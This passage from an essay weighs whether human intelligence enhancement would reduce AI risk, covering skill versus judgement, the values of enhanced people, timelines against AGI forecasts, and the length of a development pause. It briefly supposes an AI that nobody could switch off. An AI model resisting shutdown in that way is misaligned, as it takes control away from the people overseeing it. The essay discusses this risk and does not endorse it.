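Enhancement would probably help regulation less. Supporters of regulation have to explain the danger to voters and officials, almost all of whom would be unenhanced and would need time to understand it and agree on a response. Beyond some point, AI researchers might be able to evade any rule, much as people evade taxes or pirate films.

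Benson-Tilsen says he does not believe everything on his list, which he compiled to see whether anything could change his mind. Some of the items made him hesitate, but he still favours enhancement.

### What if skill improves and judgement does not?

Benson-Tilsen asks his readers to imagine a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The result would be a disaster unless the child also had an adult's self-control, in which case the child would do little damage.

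The same can happen with a technical skill. Suppose a scientist carries out ten hazardous experiments a year and wrongly judges one of them to be safe. If an enhancement made her technical work ten times as fast but didn't improve her judgement, she would make ten such mistakes a year and be more dangerous than before. If her judgement improved tenfold too, she would misjudge one experiment in a hundred, so she would make one mistake a year while doing ten times as much work. In most fields people could tolerate the extra mistakes, but a single mistake that produced an AI nobody could switch off could be catastrophic.

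Enhancement is likely to be lopsided because laboratories can only select for what they can measure. Researchers have IQ tests, but a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that they have no comparable test of wisdom, and that collecting enough data to enhance it would take a very long time.

Psychologists have some evidence that high intelligence does not guarantee good judgement. In a 2013 review, Stanovich, West and Toplak concluded that intelligent people are hardly less prone than others to "myside bias", the habit of judging evidence in favour of what they already believe. Kahan and colleagues (2017) gave Americans a table of results to interpret. People who were good with numbers did better when the table was about a skin cream, but when it was about gun control, they did better mainly if the right answer suited their politics. Skill with numbers therefore widened the gap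 between the two parties. Some later attempts to repeat this experiment have not found the same pattern.

But decision-making skill and cognitive ability are only partly separate. In 2007, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff found that people who did well on tests of decision-making also tended to do well on tests of cognitive ability. Decision-making scores still helped predict who avoided bad outcomes in life after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

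So a genetic increase in IQ would probably improve judgement somewhat. If the two correlate at .3, and raising IQ raises judgement at that rate, a child who gained 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SD, would gain 1 SD in judgement. That is a real benefit, but her technical ability would increase much more. An implant like Human Calculator might not improve her judgement at all.

Another commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that intelligence must contribute little to strategic competence, because about 11 million people should have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the risk from AI. The 11 million is probably too high, because it assumes a global average of 100. An average of 90 would give about a million. Either way, this is weak evidence, since many of these people may have judged the risk to be small or never looked into it.

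Benson-Tilsen replies that strategic competence needs both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified, so raising intelligence would greatly help people who already have those traits. If one person in a thousand has them, a million enhanced children would include about a thousand with both the traits and high intelligence. Those thousand could achieve a lot, but they might not be able to stop the most reckless of the others.

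### Would enhanced people want what we want?

A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that the central difficulty of alignment, raising a mind's intelligence without changing what it wants, also applies to people. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be manageable because modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They would enhance people slowly, starting with the visibly altruistic. Their answer is fairly convincing for a child with an unusually good combination of ordinary genes, but less so for an adult who relies on devices for much of her thinking.

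An enhanced child's upbringing could still affect her values. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first parents to use the technology may be unusually willing to ignore social norms, and may pass that attitude on. Some enhanced children might grow up resentful if other people persecuted them. Adults might also find it hard to tell when a much cleverer child was lying or mistaken, and the child might learn to trust her own judgement too much.

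It also matters who gets enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a carefully chosen team in a well-designed institution, and accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use the technology, because he thinks restricting it would be unfair and impractical. Choosing a few trustworthy people would concentrate power, while open access would spread it more widely, including to reckless people. In practice, rich people and countries might well get the technology first, and a government that felt left behind could rush to build AI in response.

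The proposal is also divisive, as the title of Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* suggests. Benson-Tilsen worries that a long public fight about enhancement would distract people from AI and make international agreements harder to reach.

Enhanced people might become dangerous even if nobody built a superintelligence. A group of them could seize power or develop new weapons. But they could not copy themselves or think millions of times faster than everyone else, so others would have more chance to notice and respond than they would with a superintelligent machine. Building such a machine may be the most dangerous thing enhanced people could do.

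### Would they arrive in time?

The year 2030 may be too early for a couple to have a genetically enhanced child. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen estimates that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could plausibly have strong enhancement methods within five to ten years, or 2031 at the earliest. Another participant guesses about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up safely before anyone attempted larger changes.

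The child would finish university around 2052 and a doctorate around 2057. The table compares her age with recent forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

| Forecast or event | Year | Her age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median on the forecasting site Metaculus (July 2026) | 2032 | 2 |
| The same forecast with a two-year delay | 2034 | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | 17 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | 20 |
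| She finishes her doctorate | 2057 | 27 |

The delay in the second row is the extra year or two that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for in September 2026. It might be very useful to today's safety researchers, but the child would not yet have started school. In April 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would double five or six times in two years.

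The Forecasting Research Institute's medians are much later, partly because its definition requires an AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both medians also assume that the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that an 80% chance, and together their answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On these forecasts, the child would more likely than not reach 20 before AGI arrived. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

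Superintelligence could arrive several years after AGI. If AGI arrived in 2050 and superintelligence ten years later, the child would be 30 by then, with only a few years of research behind her. If AGI arrived in 2032 and the gap were the same, she would be 12.

### Could a pause or AI itself provide the time?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement would not help if superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2032. They want governments to halt AI development first, then give many enhanced researchers years or decades to work on alignment. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032, and these researchers needed ten years after finishing their doctorates in 2057, the halt would have to last about 35 years. Nobody knows whether governments could keep an agreement to halt AI development for that long.

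Supporters can reply that a long halt also needs a purpose. A participant in the discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* says it would be unfortunate to win a pause without a plan for using it. Another participant hopes that the prospect of many human geniuses would make AGI look less necessary.

Slow progress in AI could provide the time without any agreement, and Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a substantial chance that AGI is still decades away. In that case, starting early would help. The experts' answers imply a 40% chance that AGI arrives between 2050 and 2100. If that chance is spread evenly over those years, having enhanced researchers ready ten years sooner would add about 8 percentage points to the chance that they arrive before AGI, though they would still have to use the time well.

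AI could also speed up enhancement research, and Yudkowsky and Soares think carefully targeted biotech systems might help. Such a system could perhaps identify which genetic variants affect the brain or design safer editing tools, but edited children would still need time to grow up. Even if it perfected embryo editing by the end of 2026, the first of these children would not finish their doctorates until the mid-2050s. AI would therefore help most with methods for enhancing adults, where most of the delay comes from research and testing.

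Research on enhancing human intelligence could help AI developers first. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. AI has since advanced a long way without much of that understanding, but more could still help. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to decode how the brain represents thoughts, AI researchers might use the half-understood findings before anyone could build a working implant. An AI-assisted programme to enhance adults could then hasten superintelligence, even though its purpose was to make superintelligence safe.
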